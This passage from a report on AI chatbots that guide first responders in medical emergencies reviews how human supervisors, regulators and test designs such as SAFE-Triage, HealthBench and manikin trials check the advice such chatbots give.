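| Dispatcher, during the call | A misread sign, a wrong or missing step, a failure to send help | In time | In time | In time |
| Clinician, before the advice goes out | Wrong advice or urgency that shows in the transcript | Too late | Too late | Usually in time |
| Clinician, when a rule applies | Only errors that trigger the rule | Only if watching live | Only if watching live | In time, if someone responds |
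| Instructor, during training | Faults in teaching material, a habit of accepting bad advice | In time, if the trainee remembers | In time, if the trainee remembers | In time, if the trainee remembers |
| Reviewer, afterwards | Faults that recur across many records | Helps later patients only | Helps later patients only | May allow a call back |

### Dispatchers on the live call

The dispatcher is the natural supervisor for someone using a chatbot in an emergency, because the two are already talking. But a dispatcher can't see the chatbot's answers, and will catch a bad one only if the caller reads it out or describes what he is doing. A responder who uses both should keep the call on speaker and follow the dispatcher when the chatbot's advice differs.

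That arrangement is largely untested. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Only two used language models, and both tested them on simulated calls or written scenarios. In one, GPT-4o mini's choice of which ambulance request should come first matched the paramedics' choice 76.5% of the time.

The most informative trial of AI support for dispatchers took place in Copenhagen and used an older kind of software. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a machine-learning system that analyzed live emergency calls and updated its estimate of the chance of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The main analysis covered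 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but there was little room for improvement. The trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. Even a perfect response to the alerts would have added only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference that Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect. The result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points.

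Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But only 17.8% of its alerts were for real arrests, so dispatchers saw between four and five false alerts for each true one. That probably explains why, in 22 of the 318 arrests, the dispatcher had an alert on the screen but did not recognise the arrest.

Ignoring the alerts was understandable but probably a mistake. An 18% chance of cardiac arrest is far above any sensible threshold for asking again about breathing. Treating every alert as an arrest would have caught 54 more arrests and required 1,519 extra ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest, which would have increased ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%.

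Better compliance would not have solved everything, because the software was out of service for about a quarter of calls during the trial. Lee and colleagues also describe a later analysis that linked the software's missed arrests to misleading descriptions, reports of normal breathing and language barriers. These problems mislead dispatchers too, so the software probably helps least on the calls where dispatchers most need it.

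A Swedish trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), had a slightly better result. Dispatch nurses were given risk scores for low-priority patients when there were too few ambulances. According to Lee and colleagues, nurses with the scores prioritised correctly in 68.3% of cases, compared with 62.5% without them. The difference was barely significant, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

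Software can also prompt dispatchers to send callers to less urgent care, a use that needs more caution. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that since December 2023 software from the Danish company Corti has listened to the city's emergency medical calls and suggested which to transfer to a nurse line. Transfers rose by 32%. The fire department's medical director had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but they did not.

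Patients transferred to the nurse line can wait hours for an ambulance, and the city does not track those waits. The department also has no figures on whether the software improves outcomes. A wrong prompt in Seattle could leave a seriously ill person waiting, and this might go unnoticed, while in Copenhagen a wrong prompt at worst led to an unnecessary ambulance trip.

Neither the trials nor the Seattle programme shows what happens when a bystander receives AI advice directly. The trials suggest that accurate software can have surprisingly little effect on what a trained person does.

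### Physicians who approve the advice first

A stricter safeguard is to withhold all medical advice until a physician has approved it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that works this way.

1. The chatbot interviews the patient without offering a diagnosis or treatment. A second model screens each reply and rewrites any that contains personal medical advice, up to three times.
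2. The system writes a case summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient.
3. A physician reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 written cases. The chatbot, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each interviewed the patient in every case, and none was allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Independent raters judged the overall result favourably in 68.3% of the chatbot's cases, compared with 35.0% for the physicians and 43.3% for the other clinicians.

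The review step contributed little to that success. The physicians' edits improved the chatbot's diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. Raters also thought the physicians had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the physicians had no training in this kind of review and that raters may just have preferred different wording. The human groups were also doing an unfamiliar job, so their scores are weak evidence of how they perform in ordinary practice.

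Reviewers did consistently correct invented or misremembered details. In one case, the chatbot's summary left out a pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician can find that kind of error by comparing the summary with the transcript. It is much harder to notice a question that the chatbot never asked, and on average it covered only 64.2% of the red flags listed for each case. (A good clinician would not ask about all of them either, and the human groups covered fewer.)

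Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but a first responder still gets no advice until a physician is free. Even a much faster service would be too slow in an emergency. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. Someone losing 100 ml of blood a minute could lose 1.5 litres in that time. Mo excludes high-risk conversations, which seems right.

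Having clinicians approve each answer before the user sees it suits problems such as a rash or a mild fever that has lasted several days. For emergencies, clinicians could approve a small set of fixed instructions in advance, which an app could show immediately while everything else goes through the slower review.

### Clinicians who step in when a rule applies

A supervisor can also let the conversation run and interrupt only under set conditions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AMIE and 100 patients at a Boston clinic. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, while a physician watched on a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the AI caused serious distress, if its replies could do clinical harm, or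 if the patient asked.

The physicians stopped none of the chats but spoke up three times, once to correct the date of an operation, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care.

Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The rate among people in an emergency could be much higher, because clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and patients had to use a computer rather than a phone.

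Live supervision is fast enough for any emergency, but it requires one physician per conversation. A second planned check, in which clinicians were supposed to read the chat before seeing the patient, was less dependable. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read it.

Calling a clinician only when needed takes fewer people, but a clinician still has to be available to answer. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for 20 community health workers in India, who typically have a few weeks of training. The chatbot forwarded questions it couldn't answer to 15 nurse-midwives and waited for at least three of them to agree on an answer.

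Over 107 days, the chatbot forwarded 264 clinical questions, and the nurse-midwives agreed on answers to 19. Individual replies took 31 hours on average, and agreed answers took 59. By then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

The nurse-midwives' reasons for not answering would apply to many services. They had no incentive to do the extra work and found some questions too basic. Other questions were too vague, such as a dosing question that did not specify whether the patient was the mother or the newborn, and the system gave them no way to ask for clarification. Some nurse-midwives also feared that colleagues would judge them for admitting on record that they did not know, so making supervisors accountable can discourage them from replying.

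A rule like this one also works only when the model detects its own uncertainty, so a confidently wrong answer would never be referred to a clinician. A safer rule for first responders would be triggered by reported facts, such as unresponsiveness or difficulty breathing, and would connect the responder to the emergency number rather than to a clinician's inbox.

### A language model that checks clinicians

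*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which a language model checked the work of trained staff, rather than the reverse. The trial ran in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025 and involved 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. For 52 of them, GPT-4o read the notes they entered during a consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. The other 51 used the same record system without GPT-4o.

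Agweyu and colleagues analysed 9,347 consultations. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference was not statistically significant, and the model may have either reduced or increased failures.

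The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failure, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Experts reviewed 2,000 records and found that clinicians with the model were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Either these improvements were too small to affect patients within two weeks, or they were partly in the notes rather than in the care.

The red alerts provide the most relevant evidence on supervision. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so at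 least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions departed from it partly or entirely.

The panel worked from records, whereas the clinicians had seen the patients and may have known things they did not write down. Still, a gap this large suggests that the clinicians dismissed a lot of good advice. The alert appeared automatically, and its explanation had no obvious flaws. Showing correct advice to trained people is not enough to get them to use it.

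The trial does not show that the same model would be safe for a bystander, who can't catch bad advice the way a clinician can. The trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency stabilisation. It found no serious harm from the model, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

### When a human check adds errors

The Copenhagen dispatchers and Kenyan clinicians often disregarded good advice, while the dermatology physicians described earlier sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. A reviewer who can't reliably tell good advice from bad will make both mistakes, and the proportion of each depends on how often the model is wrong.

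Suppose a model's answers are wrong at a rate *e*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s, or equivalently e > s ÷ (s + c).

Review can add more errors than it removes when few answers are wrong. For example, a reviewer might correct 60% of wrong answers but introduce errors into 2% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewer leaves 20 uncorrected and adds 19, which reduces the total to 39. If only 20 are wrong, the reviewer leaves 8 and adds about 20, which raises the total to 28. This reviewer reduces errors only when more than about 3% of answers are wrong to begin with. The same effect may partly explain the AMIE results, in which physicians' edits tended to lower the quality of the chatbot's diagnoses but improve those of the human groups. Vedadi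 and colleagues suggest that chance could also explain the pattern, since results that start unusually high tend to fall.

Some errors do far more harm than others, so it makes sense for reviewers to look mainly for the dangerous ones. It also makes sense to let reviewers raise the urgency of a recommendation freely but require them to give a reason before lowering it.

Workload makes these errors more likely. A reviewer who has approved 200 good answers in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, and a long summary takes more effort to check. AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the human ones, and reviewing them took slightly more time. Pressure from managers could also increase deference to the software. Seattle dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, but Emily Brice, of the nonprofit Northwest Health Law Advocates, told Beekman that rewarding them for agreeing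 with the software could weaken their role as a check on it.

### Instructors and practice at rejecting bad advice

Supervision during training avoids the delay because it happens before the emergency, but there is little evidence on how to do it. *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* (de Raad, Chakroun-Walha and colleagues, 2025) found only 15 studies, none from a low-resource setting. Fourteen were proof-of-concept studies outside actual training. Seven tested whether cameras or sensors could measure how well someone gives chest compressions. This feedback is useful, and a text chatbot cannot provide it. The measurements were generally better for compression rate than for depth.

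The only comparison with conventional teaching involved 70 nursing students learning to resuscitate newborns. Those who worked on cases generated by ChatGPT scored higher on a written test afterwards than those taught conventionally. However, nursing students have far more medical background than people on a first-aid course, and a written test does not measure what someone does in an emergency.

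Two of the other studies show why an instructor should check AI-made teaching material. Researchers led by Zhu used an image generator to draw CPR illustrations and heart tracings. The CPR pictures were clear and usable, but the tracings lacked a standard part of the heartbeat. In a study led by Scquizzato, laypeople rated ChatGPT's answers about cardiac arrest as good or excellent even though the answers scored as difficult on a readability measure, so trainees' approval is a poor substitute for an instructor's check.

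An instructor could follow these steps for a chatbot that trainees may use later. The steps are untested, but they target errors that researchers have found in chatbots' first-aid answers.

1. Write about ten messages in the words trainees would use, including vague ones such as "he's just drunk".
2. Send each message several times in new chats, because the answers vary.
3. Compare the answers with the local guideline, and mark missing and unnecessary steps as well as wrong ones.
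4. Read each opening sentence on its own, since a frightened person may get no further.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model or the guideline changes.

Trainees also need practice deciding when to reject an answer. None of the 15 studies tested this. An instructor could hand out cards with a situation on one side and a chatbot's advice on the other, and have each trainee write down what they would do before turning the card over.

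| Situation | Advice on the card | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with diabetes does not respond | Give her a sugary drink | Reject it, because an unresponsive person should have nothing by mouth |
| A man has collapsed and gasps now and then | Roll him onto his side and watch him | Reject it, call for help and start compressions |
| A forearm wound keeps bleeding heavily despite firm pressure | Put a manufactured tourniquet 5 to 7 cm above the wound and leave it on | Follow it |
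| A man of 60 has chest pain after moving furniture | It is probably a strained muscle, so rest until tomorrow | Reject it and call for help |

Without the third card, a trainee who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A real exercise would need more correct answers, ideally including some that sound alarming, and instructors should score how well trainees accept good advice separately from how well they reject bad advice. A trainee who has learned the steps well enough to pass may not need the chatbot for those emergencies. The exercise would be most useful for situations the course covers only briefly, but trainees are also worst at spotting errors in those situations.

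### Reviewing records afterwards

Review after the event comes too late to help someone in cardiac arrest, but it can reveal faults that no single case would show. The Danish analysis, for example, linked missed arrests to reports of normal breathing. Software can extend such review to far more cases. Seattle's fire department first used Corti's software to check completed calls, because its staff could listen to only a small percentage of them.

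A useful record has to include the software's advice, what the person did and what happened to the patient. Without the patient's outcome, a reviewer can tell whether dispatchers followed a prompt but not whether they should have. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping auditable records of the AI's outputs, the dispatcher's overrides and the final decisions. They also recommend continued monitoring, since a system's accuracy can fall as protocols and patients change.

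Ordinary chatbots fall largely outside this kind of review. The conversation is stored in the responder's account and on the company's servers, while the ambulance service and hospital know what happened to the patient. Unless the responder mentions the chatbot, nobody is likely to connect the two. Ambulance crews could help by asking what advice the responder received, much as they ask which medicines the patient has taken.

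### Who answers for harm

The law generally treats a bystander who tries to help much more leniently than a company that sells advice. Every American state has some form of Good Samaritan law. Under these laws, someone who gives unpaid emergency help in good faith is usually not liable for ordinary mistakes, but can be liable for gross negligence. Some countries, including France and Germany, make it an offence to withhold help that a person could safely give.

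These laws mostly predate chatbots, and the ChatCPR team considers it an open question whether they protect someone coached by software. They probably do in many cases, because the usual tests concern the helper's own conduct, and following plausible instructions is consistent with good faith. Someone who follows a chatbot's instructions instead of a dispatcher's may have weaker protection.

Protection for the helper may not cover the software's maker. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

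Supervision can shift responsibility to someone with little power to prevent the harm. In the AMIE design, the approving physician remains accountable for advice the software drafted. In Seattle, the fire department and Corti stress that the dispatcher makes the decision. But callers don't know the software is involved, so someone it helped to misdirect would have difficulty finding out that it had played a part. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that such a person has a right to know how it happened.

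US federal law excludes decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of those criteria. It replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

Under the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, which concerns whether the software supports a professional's judgment or directs it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the new version moves this limit to the fourth criterion, which requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently. The reason is that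 someone making an urgent decision may be unable to do so. The move makes little practical difference, and the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review says that at least one passage retains the old position, possibly by oversight.

The guidance covers only software for professionals, so it leaves open how software for lay responders would be regulated. Weissman and colleagues explain that software intended for patients or caregivers counts as a device whatever advice it gives, but that the FDA has no category for software intended for bystanders. A company that markets an app to coach people through emergencies should therefore expect device regulation. It is less clear whether a general chatbot would be regulated as a device, since its maker can argue that it is not intended for medical use, even if millions of people use it that way.

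The European Union's AI Act addresses emergencies more directly, listing as high-risk any AI system intended to classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching first responders, or triage emergency patients. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

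Those duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices.

The classification depends on the system's intended purpose. It clearly covers a dispatch centre's triage software, but probably not a general chatbot that a bystander asks about a bleeding arm.

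## How such guidance is tested before use

A general chatbot probably falls outside the European rules on emergency triage, so most evidence on its first-aid advice comes from voluntary tests by its developer or outside researchers. These tests range from exam questions to supervised use with real patients. The tests closest to a real emergency are the slowest, most expensive and least common.

### From exam questions to live use

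| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether the model knows the medicine | Whether it would ask for a missing fact or give steps a layperson can follow |
| Vignettes | Whether it judges urgency and gives the right steps when it has the facts | How a bystander would have described the scene |
| Simulated users | Whether it asks useful questions over several turns | Panic, vagueness and misunderstanding, unless someone writes them in |
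| People reading scenarios | What people tell the model and what they decide afterwards | Whether they would notice the signs or manage the steps |
| People acting on a manikin | How soon help begins and how well people give it | A real body, real fear and the patient's survival |
| Supervised live use | Whether the whole sequence works | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

Exam questions are useful for ruling out weak models but much less useful for choosing among strong ones, because scores near the maximum leave little room for differences between models to show, as *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* points out.

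A high score may also depend on the exact wording of the questions. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* distinguishes reliability (consistent, dependable outputs) from robustness (continued good performance when the input or setting changes). *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* tests robustness by giving 16 models unmodified MedQA exam questions, then challenging each model on the ones it answered correctly. A model that changes a correct answer when challenged may have recognised the question without working through the case. An equivalent test for first-responder guidance would describe the same emergency as several different bystanders might type it.

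Testing with thousands of simulated users is cheap, but in the Oxford study they did better than real people and poorly predicted which cases people found hard. Testing real people on written scenarios avoids that problem, although the scenarios describe signs that responders would have to notice for themselves in an emergency.

*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify deploying them. That seems right for first aid, where much depends on the responder. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) acknowledges that leading models now match or beat clinicians on some reasoning tasks, but notes that most of the studies use simulated vignettes and so do not establish safety in real care.

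Developers of medical AI have sometimes skipped the later tests. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a review of 62 AI models developed during the COVID-19 pandemic. None was fit for clinical use, largely because the training data did not match the patients and nobody had tested the models on new patients as they arrived. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and found that software ranked adult emergency patients by risk quite well, with a pooled score of 0.874, where 0.5 is guessing. They still want trials at several hospitals before routine use, because software that ranks patients well may not send the right people for help at a particular threshold.

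Live testing can begin without exposing anyone to bad advice. In a silent run, the software processes real calls and records the advice it would have given, but neither the caller nor the dispatcher sees it. The Copenhagen trial hid half of its alerts in this way. A silent run shows whether the software can handle crying, poor connections and half-finished sentences, but not whether callers would follow the advice. The next stage therefore has to let some people hear it while a dispatcher listens and can interrupt.

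### SAFE-Triage, a framework for triage tools

Most tests of triage tools measure only whether the tool chose the right level of urgency. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader framework called SAFE-Triage, which scores a tool on 13 qualities. These cover its clinical performance (including whether it asked enough questions), its communication with the patient, and the summary it writes for a clinician to check.

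A test of the framework compared two tools. In one, GPT-5.2 handled the whole task from written instructions. The other was rule-based. It asked yes-or-no questions, used a statistical model to set the urgency, and used a language model to write the accompanying text. Both tools rated 10,030 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, on a five-level scale where level 1 is the most urgent. The level a triage nurse had recorded counted as the correct answer.

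| 10,030 hospital cases | GPT-5.2 tool | Rule-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Urgency too low | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Urgency too high | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients rated too low | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Level 1 patients rated two or more levels too low | 1.9% | 45.1% |

The 13.1% and 29.8% are shares of all patients, so they are not comparable with under-triage rates among emergencies. The figures for level 1 patients are more comparable. The 67.1% is less alarming than it looks because nearly all of those patients were placed at level 2, and someone deciding at home whether to go to hospital should make the same choice at either of the top two levels. A patient whom the rule-based tool moved from level 1 to level 3, however, could be in serious danger.

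This test is less informative for lay responders than its size suggests. Every patient was ill enough for the hospital to admit, and only 43 of the 10,030 were at the two least urgent levels. A tool that rated everyone as urgent would have done little visible harm, and the results cannot show whether either tool recognises people who could safely stay at home. The comparison with the nurses was also unfair to the tools, since the nurses could see the patients and had their vital signs. The rule-based tool still did worse, even though it had the advantage that Heerschap and colleagues tested it on the same records they had used to build it.

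The other qualities could only be scored from a conversation, so Heerschap and colleagues wrote 40 vignettes from the same database and had simulated patients talk to each tool. Two critical-care clinicians rated the results from 1 to 6. Both tools scored lowest on asking enough questions, with 5.18 for the GPT-5.2 tool and 4.08 for the rule-based tool. The GPT-5.2 tool scored 5.98 for clarity. A test of urgency alone would not have shown that both tools were better at presenting their advice than at collecting the facts behind it.

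Even those scores probably overstate how well the tools would work in practice. The simulated patient talking to GPT-5.2 gave short, direct replies and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of them. Real bystanders are often unsure, and in some dialogues in Birkun's 2023 test, the caller's uncertainty kept a chatbot from reaching CPR instructions. The simulated patient talking to the rule-based tool could answer only yes or no, and anything missing from the medical record became a "no", the same default that makes ALLMTS risky for a bystander.

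The vignettes covered nine common complaints but left out injuries and most sudden neurological problems, gaps that matter for first aid. In the larger set, the GPT-5.2 tool rated 26.3% of patients with acute neurological complaints too low, twice its overall rate, and the rule-based tool rated 58.3% of them too low.

### Checklists, experts and model judges

A checklist gives the most repeatable scores. Researchers list the steps a good answer should contain and count how many are there, as the ChatCPR team did. Two people marking the same answer will usually agree, and the developer can see which step is missing. The drawbacks, as in the first-aid studies, are that every step counts equally and an answer loses no points for including advice that isn't on the list.

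Experts can weigh one fault against another, but their scores differ. The two critical-care clinicians gave identical scores 67.9% of the time for the GPT-5.2 tool and 48.7% for the rule-based tool, although most differences were a single point. Two emergency physicians who reviewed the work later were stricter, especially about how cautious the advice was. All of them knew which tool they were scoring or could see the earlier scores, so their expectations may have influenced the results.

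Clinicians also may not predict well how laypeople will judge an answer. Heerschap and colleagues asked two healthy graduate students without medical training to rate how the tools communicated. Their ranking of the answers was almost unrelated to the clinicians' ranking, with correlations of 0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The students trusted the rule-based tool much less than the clinicians thought they should. Two students provide only weak evidence about the public, but the result is a good reason to include laypeople among the raters.

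Language models can mark thousands of answers overnight, and HandsOnAid used four language models as judges. In the SAFE-Triage test, GPT-5.2's scores as a judge had an average correlation of only about 0.19 with the clinicians' scores. This is probably partly because the clinicians gave the GPT-5.2 tool nearly full marks for almost everything, which left little variation for a judge to match. Giving the judge a clinician's reference answer raised the correlation for the rule-based tool from 0.31 to 0.73 on the most important question, whether the recommended level of care was appropriate.

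Model judges did agree with the clinicians on which tool was better overall. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred the GPT-5.2 tool in 38 of 40 cases. So a model judge seems good enough to compare two versions of an assistant but not to certify that a particular answer is safe.

Simple measures of the text are a worse test of guidance. A standard readability formula gave the rule-based tool a better score, while the clinicians found the GPT-5.2 tool clearer. The formula rewards short words and sentences, so advice such as "wait and see" scores well even if it doesn't make clear what to do.

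### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench combines all three methods. Physicians write the checklist, each item has its own weight, and a language model does the marking. The benchmark consists of realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians helped to develop it. According to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard*, it has 48,562 criteria. One of its themes is emergency referral, which covers clear emergencies, problems that are emergencies only if some further fact is true, and problems that are not urgent. A model can therefore lose marks for failing to send someone to hospital or for sending them needlessly.

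Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, and harmful content has negative points. The score for an answer is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose the criteria for a woman who is gasping on the floor are these:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the responder to call an ambulance | +10 |
| Tells the responder to start compressions | +10 |
| Explains that gasping is not normal breathing | +5 |
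| Suggests putting the phone on speaker | +3 |
| Recommends the recovery position | −10 |

An answer that omits chest compressions but gets everything else right earns 18 of 28 points, or 64%. That would be a good score on HealthBench, even though the woman would get no CPR. Averages like this are useful for tracking progress, but testing an emergency assistant also requires a rule that some omissions fail the whole answer.

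HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. In the original results, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, released less than a year later, scored 60%. But scores depend heavily on which conversations and criteria the test includes, so a reported score means little without the name of the version used. OpenAI later ran seven models from that period on two smaller versions, one limited to difficult conversations and the other to criteria that several physicians had agreed on. The models scored between 0% and 31.6% on the first and between 82.6% and 92.8% on the second.

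The more recent HealthBench Professional tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* listed scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 59.0 for the version in ChatGPT for Clinicians, and 43.7 for answers written by physicians. A system called MDIA had the highest score, 62.7. According to Wizwand, the physicians had unlimited time, web access and cases from their own specialty, conditions that favored them in the comparison.

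OpenAI deliberately chose test cases that were difficult for its own recent models, and about a third came from physicians trying to make a model fail, so the scores are lower than they would be on ordinary questions. GPT-5.4 also marked the answers, including its own. It used criteria written by physicians, which limits favouritism, but a model may still give higher marks to answers in its own style. These results are not about bystanders, and the overall score on either benchmark combines emergencies with other cases.

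### What small samples allow

ChatCPR covered every basic step in 12 recorded calls. That is too few calls to show that it almost never misses a step, because a fairly unreliable assistant could have done the same by luck.

If an assistant fails in a share *p* of calls, the chance that it gets through *n* independent calls without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

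p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an assistant completes 12 test calls without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 22%. An assistant that fails in 22% of calls would still complete 12 without a failure about one time in twenty. For larger numbers of calls, the limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of calls.

| Calls without a failure | The true failure rate could still be about |
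|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show that an assistant's failure rate is below 1%, researchers need about 300 calls without a failure. If one call fails, they need about 470 calls in total to support the same claim. Comparing two assistants takes even more calls. If one fails in 10% of calls and the other in 5%, researchers need about 430 calls with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

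The formula also assumes that the test calls are a random sample of future calls. If all 300 test calls clearly describe adults collapsing at home, the formula cannot bound the failure rate for calls about drowned children or from callers who think the patient is drunk. It is better to decide how many test calls to include for each important kind of emergency than to collect a large total that may contain too few of some kinds.

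Researchers cannot reach 300 test cases by repeating the same vignette. If a model always handled heart attacks well and always got asthma wrong, 300 runs of one heart-attack case would produce no failures, and the 1% upper bound on the failure rate would hold only for that case. Repeating a case measures how much the model's answers vary, but it provides very little information about cases outside the test set.

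A standard correction estimates how many independent cases a set of repeated runs is worth. With *m* runs of each vignette:

effective number of cases = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *r* measures how alike the results for one vignette are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different vignettes) to 1 (always identical). A test that runs 15 vignettes 20 times each produces 300 answers. If there are no failures and *r* is 1, those answers give only as much information as 15 independent cases, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 18%. If there are no failures and *r* is 0.5, they give as much information as about 29 independent cases, and the rate could be as high as about 10%.

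Published totals can mislead because many responses may come from few cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses from only 60 vignettes. Heerschap and colleagues ran some of their cases 20 times per tool, and they note that this does not increase the number of independent cases. Their GPT-5.2 tool named a rare blood-clotting disorder in 6 of 100 outputs, but those 100 outputs came from only five patients.

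Repeated runs are still worth doing because a bystander gets only one answer, which may be worse than the tool's usual answer. But Harada's audit also found that consistent answers can be wrong. The rule-based tool gave the same urgency level in all 20 runs of every vignette, while the GPT-5.2 tool gave its most common level in 85% of runs. In the larger test, however, the rule-based tool under-triaged more than twice as many patients as the GPT-5.2 tool.

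### People with a manikin

A manikin with sensors can show whether advice leads to useful chest compressions. Two randomized studies from Thailand are examples of such trials. Neither used a language model, but the design would suit a test of one.

*Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues, 2026) compared two dispatcher scripts using 42 university students with no medical background or CPR training. Each student made one simulated emergency call. A randomly chosen half heard a dispatcher follow the 21-step national script, and the other half heard a shorter script of 16 single-action commands.

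| | National script | Shorter script |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the arrest within 60 seconds | 47.6% | 90.5% |
| Median time to first compression | 260 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Compressions at least 5 cm deep | 0 of 21 people | 0 of 21 people |
| Rate of 100 to 120 a minute | 2 of 21 people | 1 of 21 people |
| Mental effort (1 to 9, median) | 6 | 4 |

The students found the shorter script easier and recognised the arrest sooner. They also seemed to start compressions 72 seconds sooner, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the difference may have arisen because the shorter script left out the question about the address, which a real dispatcher needs.

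None of the 42 students pressed deeply enough. A script that said to press at least 5 cm would still have scored well on a checklist, which would not have shown that the instruction had no effect. Most students also stopped pressing when the dispatcher paused. This is a serious concern for voice assistants, because many fall silent after each reply and wait for the user to speak.

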